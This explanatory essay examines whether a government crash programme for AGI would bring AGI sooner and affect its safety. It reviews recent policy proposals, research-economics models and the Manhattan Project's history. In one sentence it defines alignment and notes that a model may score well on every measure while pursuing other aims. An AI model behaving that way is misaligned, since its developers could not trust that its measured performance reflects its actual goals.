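# Would a state crash programme speed up AGI, and what would it do to safety?

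## What a state crash programme for AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies are trying to build it. Since 2024 several officials and writers have proposed that a government take the lead through a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Such a programme might bring AGI sooner, and it might make its arrival safer or more dangerous. These effects depend largely on what the programme contains, and the proposals differ on that more than their shared comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests.

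### The basic terms

Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well on a huge set of examples and tasks. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer that runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which get the same performance from less compute, or more performance from the same compute. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result helps the developer as much as a second data centre of the same size. The distinction matters for a crash programme because a government can buy chips directly but can get new methods only through the people who might think of them.

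*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard partly because training rewards the behaviour that developers can measure, and a model may do well on every measure while pursuing something else. *Safety culture* is the set of habits and rules by which an organisation notices hazards, reports them and acts on them. A laboratory could employ excellent alignment researchers and still have a poor safety culture if its managers never delay a launch on the researchers' advice.

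A *state crash programme* is a government effort that concentrates money, people and legal priority on one technical goal, with a deadline and usually secrecy. The money may come as direct spending or as long contracts with companies. Legal priority means that suppliers must fill the programme's orders first. In the United States, the government can require this under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System by giving an order the top rating, "DX", which puts it ahead of lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders. An AI programme might also put rival companies' researchers and chips under one management. Most proposals so far include only some of these elements.

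### Proposals since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the idea most fully in June 2024, in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His scenario includes every part of a crash programme and is under way by 2027 or 2028. In it, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the economy moves to a wartime footing to make the chips. The leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's inverted commas), perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government that resembles the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site and works under heavy vetting and constant monitoring.

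Aschenbrenner presents the chapter mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks the alternatives are worse. Most of his reasons concern control. He argues that private companies cannot stop Chinese spies from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run it. He also argues that a chief executive should not command something with the military power of a nuclear arsenal. His safety argument, however, does depend on speed, because he thinks competing companies would struggle to slow down together, while a single programme with a clear lead over China could use some of that lead to solve safety problems. He leaves open whether a government would manage this competently, and calls that perhaps the most important unknown. As of December 2026 the forecast has not come true, though it still could.

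Five months later the idea reached Congress, as the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. They asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with funded multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a DX rating for items in the AI supply chain. The recommendation sets no date or budget, contains no safety provision, and does not call for secrecy or for merging laboratories. The proposal is closer to a very large procurement programme, with existing companies doing the work, than to the Manhattan Project.

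The commission defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second condition is much stricter than the first, and comes close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. A programme that aimed to meet it would run longer, and would end with a more dangerous system, than one that stopped at human level. Anyone estimating how much time a programme could save has to specify which of the two goals they mean.

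In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). He was describing a race already under way, mostly among private companies, and offered no plan for the government to build AGI.

### The Genesis Mission

Wright's department followed with the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Genesis applies AI to science and is not the programme to build AGI that the commission wanted. The two are easy to confuse because, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, federal officials have compared Genesis to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

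In the Genesis Mission, the government uses companies' AI models rather than building rival ones, since the selected research teams will work with models that industry partners make available. The Department of Energy invited teams in March 2026 to compete for $293 million and to use AI on more than 20 national challenges (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). It named the first 278 winners in July (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4. The projects address problems such as fusion, mineral extraction and chip design. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. The winners must still negotiate their awards, and the department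 may withdraw an award before it pays anything.

On the same day, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) extended the effort to more than 15 agencies, with challenges ranging from childhood cancer to the design of nuclear weapon components. Neither July announcement mentions AGI. Some of the work could still speed up AI indirectly, most obviously a plan to develop far more efficient microelectronics, partly for AI computing. That plan is one research challenge among many and has no deadline tied to AGI.

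### The argument over public ownership

By the summer of 2026, Washington was paying attention to a different proposal, that the public should own part or all of the leading AI companies. The idea had support even from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said publicly earlier that year that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Slashdot quoted the remark in *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

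Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to give the federal government half of the big AI companies. He wanted a sovereign wealth fund that would share the profits with the public, and the power to block company decisions that could harm Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Trump was drawn to the profits. In June he spoke of a "partnership" that would make the public part-owners, and officials had already held preliminary talks with AI executives about the government acquiring shares. Some on the left wanted the government to own more than half, and *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (Jacobin, 2026) makes that case. Jacobin also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that AI is a means of cheapening labour and would remain one under public ownership.

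The most detailed case for full nationalisation is conditional. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Public laboratories under congressional oversight would then develop the models, and regulated utilities would run the computers. But Schneier and Sanders reject AGI as a goal and would limit the resources used for training according to public cost and benefit, so their plan would probably delay AGI. Public ownership and a crash programme are therefore separate choices, since a state could own the laboratories and slow them down, or use contracts to speed up private ones.

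David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposed the proposal, telling conservatives that a government-controlled AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Ma reports that Sacks also thought the AI companies had brought the proposal on themselves by frightening the public about job losses. His objection is about political power, and it applies at least as strongly to a crash programme that merged the laboratories. Adam Thierer's objection bears more directly on speed. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how an economy discovers which ideas work. He expects that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that innovation would suffer whether the state took outright ownership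 or only equity stakes. This argument is much stronger against a programme that bets on one approach than against one that funds several rivals.

### Does any state run such a programme now?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor any other government has announced a crash programme to build AGI. The commission's 2024 report describes heavy Chinese subsidies for AI, but these are part of an industrial policy that also subsidises chips, batteries and robotics, and is much broader than a race to AGI. A secret programme could exist, though one that needed its own giant data centres would be hard to hide.

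The vocabulary of recent American announcements can give the opposite impression. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the administration now prefers "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It uses the new term for AI in general, so the official website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists Genesis as "SI-for-Science". The policy that came with the new name was light. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Company executives also signed a voluntary accord.

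A few days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its members: Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Their job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups, among others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. He also did not announce a laboratory, a budget or a date for AGI.

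### Manhattan, Apollo or neither

Objections to the nuclear analogy affect what one should expect from a programme built on it. Gibbons grants that the comparison is useful in one respect, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, whereas an AI model released to the public may do damage later, when someone misuses it. A state that guarded its AI as closely as its warheads would therefore prevent some misuse, but it would also give up most of the ordinary uses that make the technology valuable.

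The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing AI with the Manhattan Project because the two were funded and run differently. In a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic under a title meaning "AI is not the new Manhattan Project", Tooze (2026) describes the bomb as a model of state-led industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of private search engines and advertising algorithms. The technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race to AGI became more expensive. The business leaders in charge have large conflicts of interest, so many listeners suspected a commercial motive when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk. Tooze also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the hydrogen bomb created that larger danger in the 1950s.

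In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer Apollo, the civilian programme that put people on the Moon, as the model for a state AGI programme. By their estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of US national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Apollo worked in the open and produced technology with many uses, while the Manhattan Project was military, secret and served a single use. They expect AGI to resemble electricity more than a bomb, in that a country gains from it by using it widely, and people will not widely use what they do not trust. They warn that nuclear power lost the US public's trust even though, by their count, it has killed only 11 people in the country in 70 years. They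 add that secrecy would come too late, since the main methods have been spreading around the world since 2017, and that China might win a militarised race to build power stations and data centres.

Their own programme would pay for AI education, safety research, energy supply, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. Much of this would spread AI through the economy, and only some of it would bring AGI closer. The contrast with the Manhattan Project is also slightly overstated, since Apollo too had a single goal, a deadline and a rival. Their model differs mainly in removing secrecy and military control, which a government could drop from any crash programme. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distrusts both analogies because it sees them as a way for companies to present any restraint on their power as unpatriotic. It also argues that promoting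 national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

### What to compare a programme with

For any of these designs, we need to ask how much sooner AGI would arrive and whether it would be more or less safe. Tooze's history shows why we cannot simply apply the answers from the 1940s. No company was building an atomic bomb in 1942, so nearly everything the Manhattan Project achieved was a gain over what would otherwise have happened. An AGI programme would start in a field where private companies already spend enormous sums on the same goal.

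The time saved is the difference between when those companies would have reached AGI without the programme and when someone reaches it with the programme in place. If the companies would have succeeded in 2031 and the programme succeeds in 2030, it has saved one year, whatever it cost. The programme could also delay AGI if a forced merger drove researchers away or held up work that was going well. The effect also depends on whether the state takes over the private effort or adds to it, because a separate programme would compete with the companies for people and chips.

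The same baseline applies to safety. AI companies already work under pressure from rivals, keep trade secrets and have commercial reasons to release models early. A state programme might be safer than these companies despite serious faults, or more dangerous despite better rules if it left less time to solve alignment.

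## When extra money speeds research and when it does not

A crash programme saves time only if researchers can turn its money into faster progress. That depends as much on the state of the problem as on the budget, so a government that misjudges the problem can spend heavily for little gain.

### Divisible problems and the runway

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when a Manhattan Project could achieve AGI. Their answer depends on the problem's *divisibility* (they call it "surface area"), which is how far researchers can split it and work on the pieces at the same time. Some problems need a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each of which depends on the one before, and a thousand extra PhDs will hardly speed up the series. Other problems come with a *roadmap*, a list of well-defined sub-problems whose solution would reach the goal. A government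 can then speed up progress by funding a team for each sub-problem.

Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1932 the US government could have spent 0.4, 4 or 40 per cent of national output on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still had no bomb by 1935, because physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. Officials in 1932 could not have set up teams to work on isotope separation or explosive lenses (shaped charges that squeeze a bomb's core evenly), because nobody knew that a bomb would need them.

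The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina write in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that by 1942 the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and had to add very little to it. Most of its $2 billion went on engineering problems that its leaders could state in a sentence, such as how to separate enough uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238.

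The 1932 thought experiment supports only the conclusion that a huge budget could not have produced a bomb in three years. The money could still have brought the bomb forward somewhat by paying for more physicists and more experiments. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it, and if more physicists had been working in the field, someone might have noticed.

Levin and Maas call the period after a roadmap appears the "runway", and a state's attempt to exploit it a "sprint". A sprint would involve spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks, equivalent to about $80 billion a year for the United States when they wrote. Ordinary scientific megaprojects are far smaller. The Human Genome Project spent about $400 million a year in modern money, and the international fusion reactor ITER just under $2 billion. A successful sprint would shorten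 a path of ten years or more to between three and a half years, the length of the Manhattan Project, and eight years, the length of Apollo.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI would have a runway but that the field had not reached it, because researchers still had to discover something basic about human-level thought. They also took seriously the possibility that the field had already reached it. If developers could achieve AGI just by giving models like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, more parameters, data and compute, a rich government could have started at once and overtaken OpenAI. The third possibility was that AGI would never have a runway, because it depended on one last theoretical discovery that would then work on existing computers. No government could plan for such a discovery or do much to hurry it.

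Levin and Maas considered this last case unlikely because the most comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the Large Hadron Collider, all finished with a large engineering effort. That is weak evidence, since every project on their list reached its goal, and projects that never found a roadmap don't become famous as feats of engineering. They do mention one such project in a footnote, an American effort to build intelligent machines in the 1980s that started too soon.

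### Signs that a field is ready

Levin and Maas propose six signs that a field has reached the runway, or is getting close:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would together produce AGI, and a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the Moon.
- They can estimate how performance rises with compute, data and other things that money buys.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent, because twice as many PhDs do not produce twice as many theories.
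- Each likely bottleneck has several possible solutions, so that a programme can fund *parallel approaches* and lose no time when one fails.
- Experiments give results quickly. If a system needs a year of training in the physical world, even the richest programme has to wait a year.
- The people with the most inside knowledge change their behaviour. A laboratory might suddenly seek and receive vastly more money, or a government might become more nationalistic about AI research.

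Levin and Maas based their verdict mainly on the last sign. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development (R&D) and could have paid for it. Levin and Maas inferred that nobody had a convincing plan to reach AGI. Leading AI companies now raise and spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so the same reasoning suggests that well-informed people believe more money speeds up progress.

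That inference was never very secure in either direction. Investors may pay for AI because they expect to sell useful products long before AGI, or because they are copying one another. The growth in private spending also undermines part of Levin and Maas's original definition of a sprint as ten to a hundred times larger than existing projects and effectively beyond private means. Companies already work at a scale comparable to a state programme spending $80 billion a year.

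This idea is easier to apply in hindsight. Anyone can now list the sub-problems of the atomic bomb because the Manhattan Project solved them, but a planner who draws up such a list for AGI cannot know whether an essential item is missing. Levin and Maas accept that their signs are vague, and explain that if they could make them fully concrete, they would already know how close AGI was. They also accept that states may misjudge when to start a sprint, and imagine a world in which nine out of ten sprints start too early.

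Their account of incentives implies that governments are more likely to start early. A government that thinks it can reach AGI quickly will suspect that its rival can too, and may begin at once to avoid coming second, even if it doubts that the field is ready. A crash programme would then be better evidence of the government's fears than of the state of the science.

It would also be harder to tell when an AGI project had succeeded. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the first nuclear test, whereas researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. That disagreement makes it hard to list all the steps towards it. They added that nobody understood the principles of intelligence well enough to justify a crash programme. This objection is somewhat weaker now, because developers have since made AI far more capable without working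 out those principles. Theory may therefore be less of a precondition for AGI than it was for the bomb.

Levin and Maas describe divisibility as a matter of degree, although the image of a runway suggests that a field is either ready or not. Most large projects mix work that divides well with work that does not. A planner therefore needs to know how much faster the whole project would go with ten times the people, which economists have a model for estimating.

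### The idea production function

In the early 1990s the leading models of economic growth implied that a country with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries did not fit this prediction, and modified the model to match. Economists now usually write the resulting "idea production function" as

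dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists use a stand-in such as the productivity of an economy or the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which that stock grows. L is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that reflects how productive research in the field is overall. The exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) determine how the speed of growth depends on the number of researchers and the stock of ideas, respectively.

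The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce adds at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they produce them only 1.4 times as fast, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.4. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain a value below 1 by duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing, or intentional, as when several companies race to produce a more powerful chip and only the first gets the patent. Both kinds reduce the average researcher's contribution as the field becomes more crowded.

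Some of this duplication may be worth paying for in a crash programme. A government that funds five rival methods, knowing it will use only one, gets a poor return per researcher, but it may avoid years of delay if the favourite fails. A low λ therefore means that speeding up research is expensive, though an impatient government might still choose to pay for it.

The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Earlier discoveries can help later researchers, which raises φ. Researchers may also find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones, which lowers φ and can make it negative.

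*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence that it takes more and more research effort to sustain a steady rate of improvement. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace, about 35 per cent a year, hardly changed from the early 1970s, but by 2014 sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed.

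Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, restate the equation in terms of percentage growth, replacing φ with β = 1 − φ. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. They report that Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β for the US economy is about 3.1, assuming λ is 1. On those figures, each time US productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes almost nine times as many researchers.

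This strongly affects any forecast of how long a field will take to reach a goal without a crash programme, but it has less effect on the proportion of that time a programme could save. The field has to find the same ideas either way, and a workforce that is always k times larger finds them k^λ times as fast at every stage, whether the ideas are easy or hard. If the workforce would otherwise have stayed the same size, the total time shrinks by a factor of exactly k^λ, whatever the value of φ.

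### How large is λ?

λ is difficult to measure, and published estimates cover almost the whole plausible range. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, which run from about 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research input and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on the stock of ideas. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) pooled many studies of λ and found an average of only about 0.2, which implies a great deal of duplication. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals may have favoured certain results.

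Erdil and colleagues' best fit for the US economy is 1.33, which would mean that extra researchers make one another more productive. But its standard error is more than 0.8, so the true value could easily be 0.5. The data do not even rule out zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on progress, and that is hard to believe. The estimate is imprecise because the number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose smoothly for decades, which makes it hard to separate the effect of one from that of the other. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 66 years of data contain about as much information on this point as three independent observations.

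Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on λ. They use 1 as their benchmark and check their results with 0.75. They can justify a high value partly because they measure research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers. If a growing field has to hire less talented people and pays them less, each of them already counts as less than one full researcher.

They also point out that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. If a country doubles its research in a single year, people get in one another's way and the best candidates run out, whereas doubling it over a generation leaves time to train more people and open new lines of work. Nearly all the estimates come from gradual growth, so the higher ones are probably too optimistic for a crash programme, where growth is extremely sudden.

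### A worked example

Suppose a field is ten years from its goal and a government pays for ten times as many researchers. If λ is 0.5, a middling value, research then goes about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). If the researchers could divide up all the remaining work, they would finish in about 3.2 years.

Now suppose that 40 per cent of the remaining time consists of *serial steps*, which must wait for earlier ones and which more people or money cannot shorten. For example, an engineer may have to wait for a long test to finish before designing the next version. Four of the ten years stay as they are, and the other six shrink to 1.9. The total is 5.9 years, so ten times as many researchers make the field only 1.7 times as fast.

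In general, if a share s of the original time T is serial and the workforce grows by a factor k, the new time is

T × [s + (1 − s) / k^λ]

Finally, if the rush to hire doubles researchers' pay, ten times the money employs only five times as many people. The square root of five is about 2.2, so the six years of divisible work shrink to 2.7, and the total falls from ten years to 6.7.

| λ | Speed of divisible work with ten times the researchers | Ten years become | Ten years become, if pay doubles |
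|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10 times | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The serial steps take four years however much the government spends. With λ at 0.5, increasing the staff from ten times its original size to a hundred times would cut the total only from 5.9 years to 4.6. If managers could instead split half of the serial work among people working in parallel, the project would take 4.5 years with just the tenfold increase. A government in this position should care more about reorganising the serial steps than about enlarging the teams.

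These figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast for AI. The 40 per cent is an assumption, and it may overlap with λ. Some researchers interpret a low λ as a sign that research is hard to do in parallel, which is also what makes a step serial. Combining a very low λ with a large serial share may therefore count the same obstacle twice.

The example also assumes that the field would not have grown without the programme. If the number of researchers would have risen by 30 per cent a year anyway, a ten-year forecast already includes the work of the larger workforce in later years. A programme that kept the workforce ten times larger than it would otherwise have been would then finish ten years of fully divisible work in 4.7 years, compared with 3.2 in a field of constant size. Multiplying private companies' effort by a given amount therefore saves less time when those companies are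 growing faster.

### Pay instead of research

The doubling of pay in the example is also an assumption, but government research spending does raise researchers' pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) notes that most R&D spending goes on salaries. The supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when a government suddenly wants more research, part of the extra money goes on paying more for the research it already had. Using US survey data, Goolsbee found that federal R&D spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in occupations linked to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

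Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, which would mean reducing them by between just under a quarter and a third. This correction is smaller than the loss of half the budget in the worked example. But a tenfold increase in spending on one field within a few years would probably raise pay much more than ordinary federal spending does.

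In the example, higher pay wastes half the budget but delays the goal by less than ten months, because with λ at 0.5 the extra researchers would have added relatively little. A government that cared only about the date might accept the waste.

For an AGI programme, the effect on companies outside it is more serious. Goolsbee points out that companies which receive no government money must also pay the higher wages, so they do less research. A state programme would therefore make some of its progress at the expense of private laboratories working towards the same goal. Anyone who measured the programme by its own output would overstate the time it saved.

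A programme that spent most of its money on chips would put less pressure on salaries. But if manufacturers could not quickly make more chips, it would bid up chip prices instead and leave fewer chips for other buyers. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that doubling the spending in a field need not double the real research input, particularly when the field is already spending heavily.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

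One of the best-documented surges in research funding came when the annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) studies the results as a warning for other fields. The budget grew by 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66 per cent after adjusting for the costs of biomedical research, which rose faster. Over the whole decade before, it had grown by only 40 per cent in real terms.

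Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign of a matching rise in scientific output. The number of biomedical papers published by American laboratories kept growing at the same steady rate as before. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the money for basic research but did not produce a larger share of American scientific articles. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study of grants awarded between 1980 and 2000, which compared scientists who narrowly won NIH funding with others who narrowly missed it. Winning a grant made only a small difference to how much a scientist published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists.

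This evidence does not prove that the money was wasted, because nobody knows what would have happened without it and paper counts are a poor measure of quality. Most biomedical scientists believed that the doubling had speeded up discovery. The evidence fits a low short-run λ, but also a real improvement that publication counts missed.

Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that the pace of the increase was part of the problem. A new laboratory has to recruit staff and buy equipment, and setting it up disrupts the other work of the people involved. They assume that setting up five laboratories at once causes more than five times as much disruption as setting up one. If so, expanding a research force gradually would cause less disruption, but a crash programme by definition expands it quickly.

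The surge also quickly increased the number of postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates, but barely changed the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories. Most of the new researchers therefore joined existing laboratories and worked on the laboratory leaders' ideas. A field could plausibly gain many researchers this way without gaining nearly as many new lines of enquiry.

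After the boom, the budget rose by only 3 per cent in 2004 and was flat by 2006, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value by 10.9 per cent from the 2004 level. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate for grant applications fell from 35 to 24 per cent for experienced applicants and from 20.5 to 14.7 per cent for first-time applicants. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen add that scientists responded by writing more proposals, roughly two for every award by 2007. They worry that this competition pushes researchers towards safe, fashionable topics. The young people who had trained during the boom suffered most, because they were looking for permanent jobs just as laboratories were cutting staff.

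The comparison with a crash programme is imperfect because Freeman and Van Reenen judge the doubling by whether it built a larger research system that could last, whereas a crash programme aims at one result and may accept the slump afterwards. Accepting the slump is justified only if the programme reaches its goal. If it fails and then loses its funding, the field suffers the disruption without getting the result.

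### Moving scientists to new problems

NIH mostly paid for projects that scientists had proposed themselves. A crash programme has its own goal, and often needs people to switch to different work. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured the cost of getting scientists to switch by studying their responses to NIH grants for particular topics. Even a move to a marginally different topic required substantial expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes figures from an earlier version of the paper. A funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a scientist change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considers a small difference in practice.

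More productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, and Myers suggests in the published paper that this advantage may more than make up for the extra cost. In the earlier version, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. Neither version concludes that governments should leave scientists to choose for themselves.

Switching to new research topics may be easier in AI than in biomedicine, because AI researchers share more of their tools, whereas a biomedical scientist may spend a whole career on one disease or protein. A state could avoid most of the difficulty by hiring AI researchers to continue roughly what they were doing. Bringing physicists into AI, or making merged laboratories abandon their own methods for a single official one, would take more money or time, or cause some researchers to resign.

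### The supply of researchers over time

The main reply to Goolsbee is that the supply of scientists is not fixed. Freeman and Van Reenen expect higher wages to attract more talent into science in the long run. In *Innovation and Human Capital Policy* (2022), Van Reenen agrees that supply can grow, especially through immigration, but accepts that it is hard to expand quickly. Over the long run, the number of researchers per thousand workers has risen substantially, from 5.3 in 1981 to 9.2 in 2017 in the United States, and from 6.3 in 2001 to more than 15 in 2018 in South Korea.

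Van Reenen would rather have governments train more researchers than simply pay for more research, because a larger supply of researchers increases the amount of research and holds down its cost. One study Van Reenen cites estimates that three new technical universities in Finland raised the number of US patents by Finnish inventors by about 20 per cent. But such policies take many years to work, because a new university must first attract and teach students, and a doctorate alone usually takes four years or more. A crash programme with a five-year deadline would be nearly over before the first students it paid for could contribute much.

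Immigration is faster, because other countries have already done the training. Foreign-born researchers accounted for much of the growth in postdocs during the NIH doubling, and about half of them had earned their doctorates outside the United States. The Manhattan Project also benefited from immigration. Martin and Halina stress that many of the physicists who made the bomb possible had left central Europe for the United States in the 1930s, so an unusual concentration of experts was already in the country.

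A secret programme might not be able to recruit foreign researchers. Freeman and Van Reenen note that the National Security Agency and various defence laboratories hire only US citizens for critical research tasks. If an AGI programme adopted the same rule, it would exclude many of the people it could recruit most quickly and would have to compete harder for the remaining citizens. More of its money would then go into higher wages, as Goolsbee describes, even if plenty of researchers worldwide were willing to join.

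## Crash programmes that reached their goal

People who want a crash programme for AGI usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, because both reached their goals within a decade. It is harder to establish how much time their funding saved.

### What physicists knew by 1942

The American bomb effort began with very little money. A government committee on uranium first met in October 1939, and the government made its first outlay, $6,000, in February 1940 (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Total spending over the first three years was only $15 million (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). The government spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three.

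While spending was still low, physicists worked out that a bomb was possible. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and by March 1940 American experimenters had shown that slow neutrons split this isotope rather than the common uranium-238. But a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the metal had reacted. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, reported that fast neutrons would work, that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Meanwhile Glenn Seaborg's team in Berkeley had identified plutonium, a new element that a nuclear reactor could make from uranium-238, and found that it split even more readily than uranium-235. It also looked much easier to purify, because chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, whereas the two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical.

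Much was still unknown. Nobody had run a reactor or separated uranium isotopes in useful quantities. Seaborg's chemistry worked on microscopic samples, and a factory would have to scale it up about a billion times. Even the amount of material needed for a bomb was uncertain. Theorists doubled their estimate in late 1942, and in July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimates. Still, managers could give each of these problems to a separate team, so the project had a roadmap.

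The roadmap's physics estimates were much more accurate than its cost estimates. Ord finds that the uranium bomb was about four times as powerful as MAUD predicted, while the plants that made its uranium cost more than 40 times as much as predicted. American officials did little better, originally estimating about $148 million for a whole project that ended up costing $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service comparison by Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

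### Several routes at once

By May 1942 the scientists in charge had four possible ways to make bomb material. Electromagnetic separation sent a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter isotope more. Gaseous diffusion pushed uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily. Centrifuges spun the gas so that the heavier isotope moved outwards. The fourth way was to make plutonium in a reactor. The scientists could not pick a favourite, so they recommended taking all four to the pilot stage and planning full production for each.

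General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took over in September, kept up this approach. He told the reactor designers in Chicago that a wrong decision was better than no decision, and to pursue more than one design if none stood out. In November his committee cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, and continued with the other three methods.

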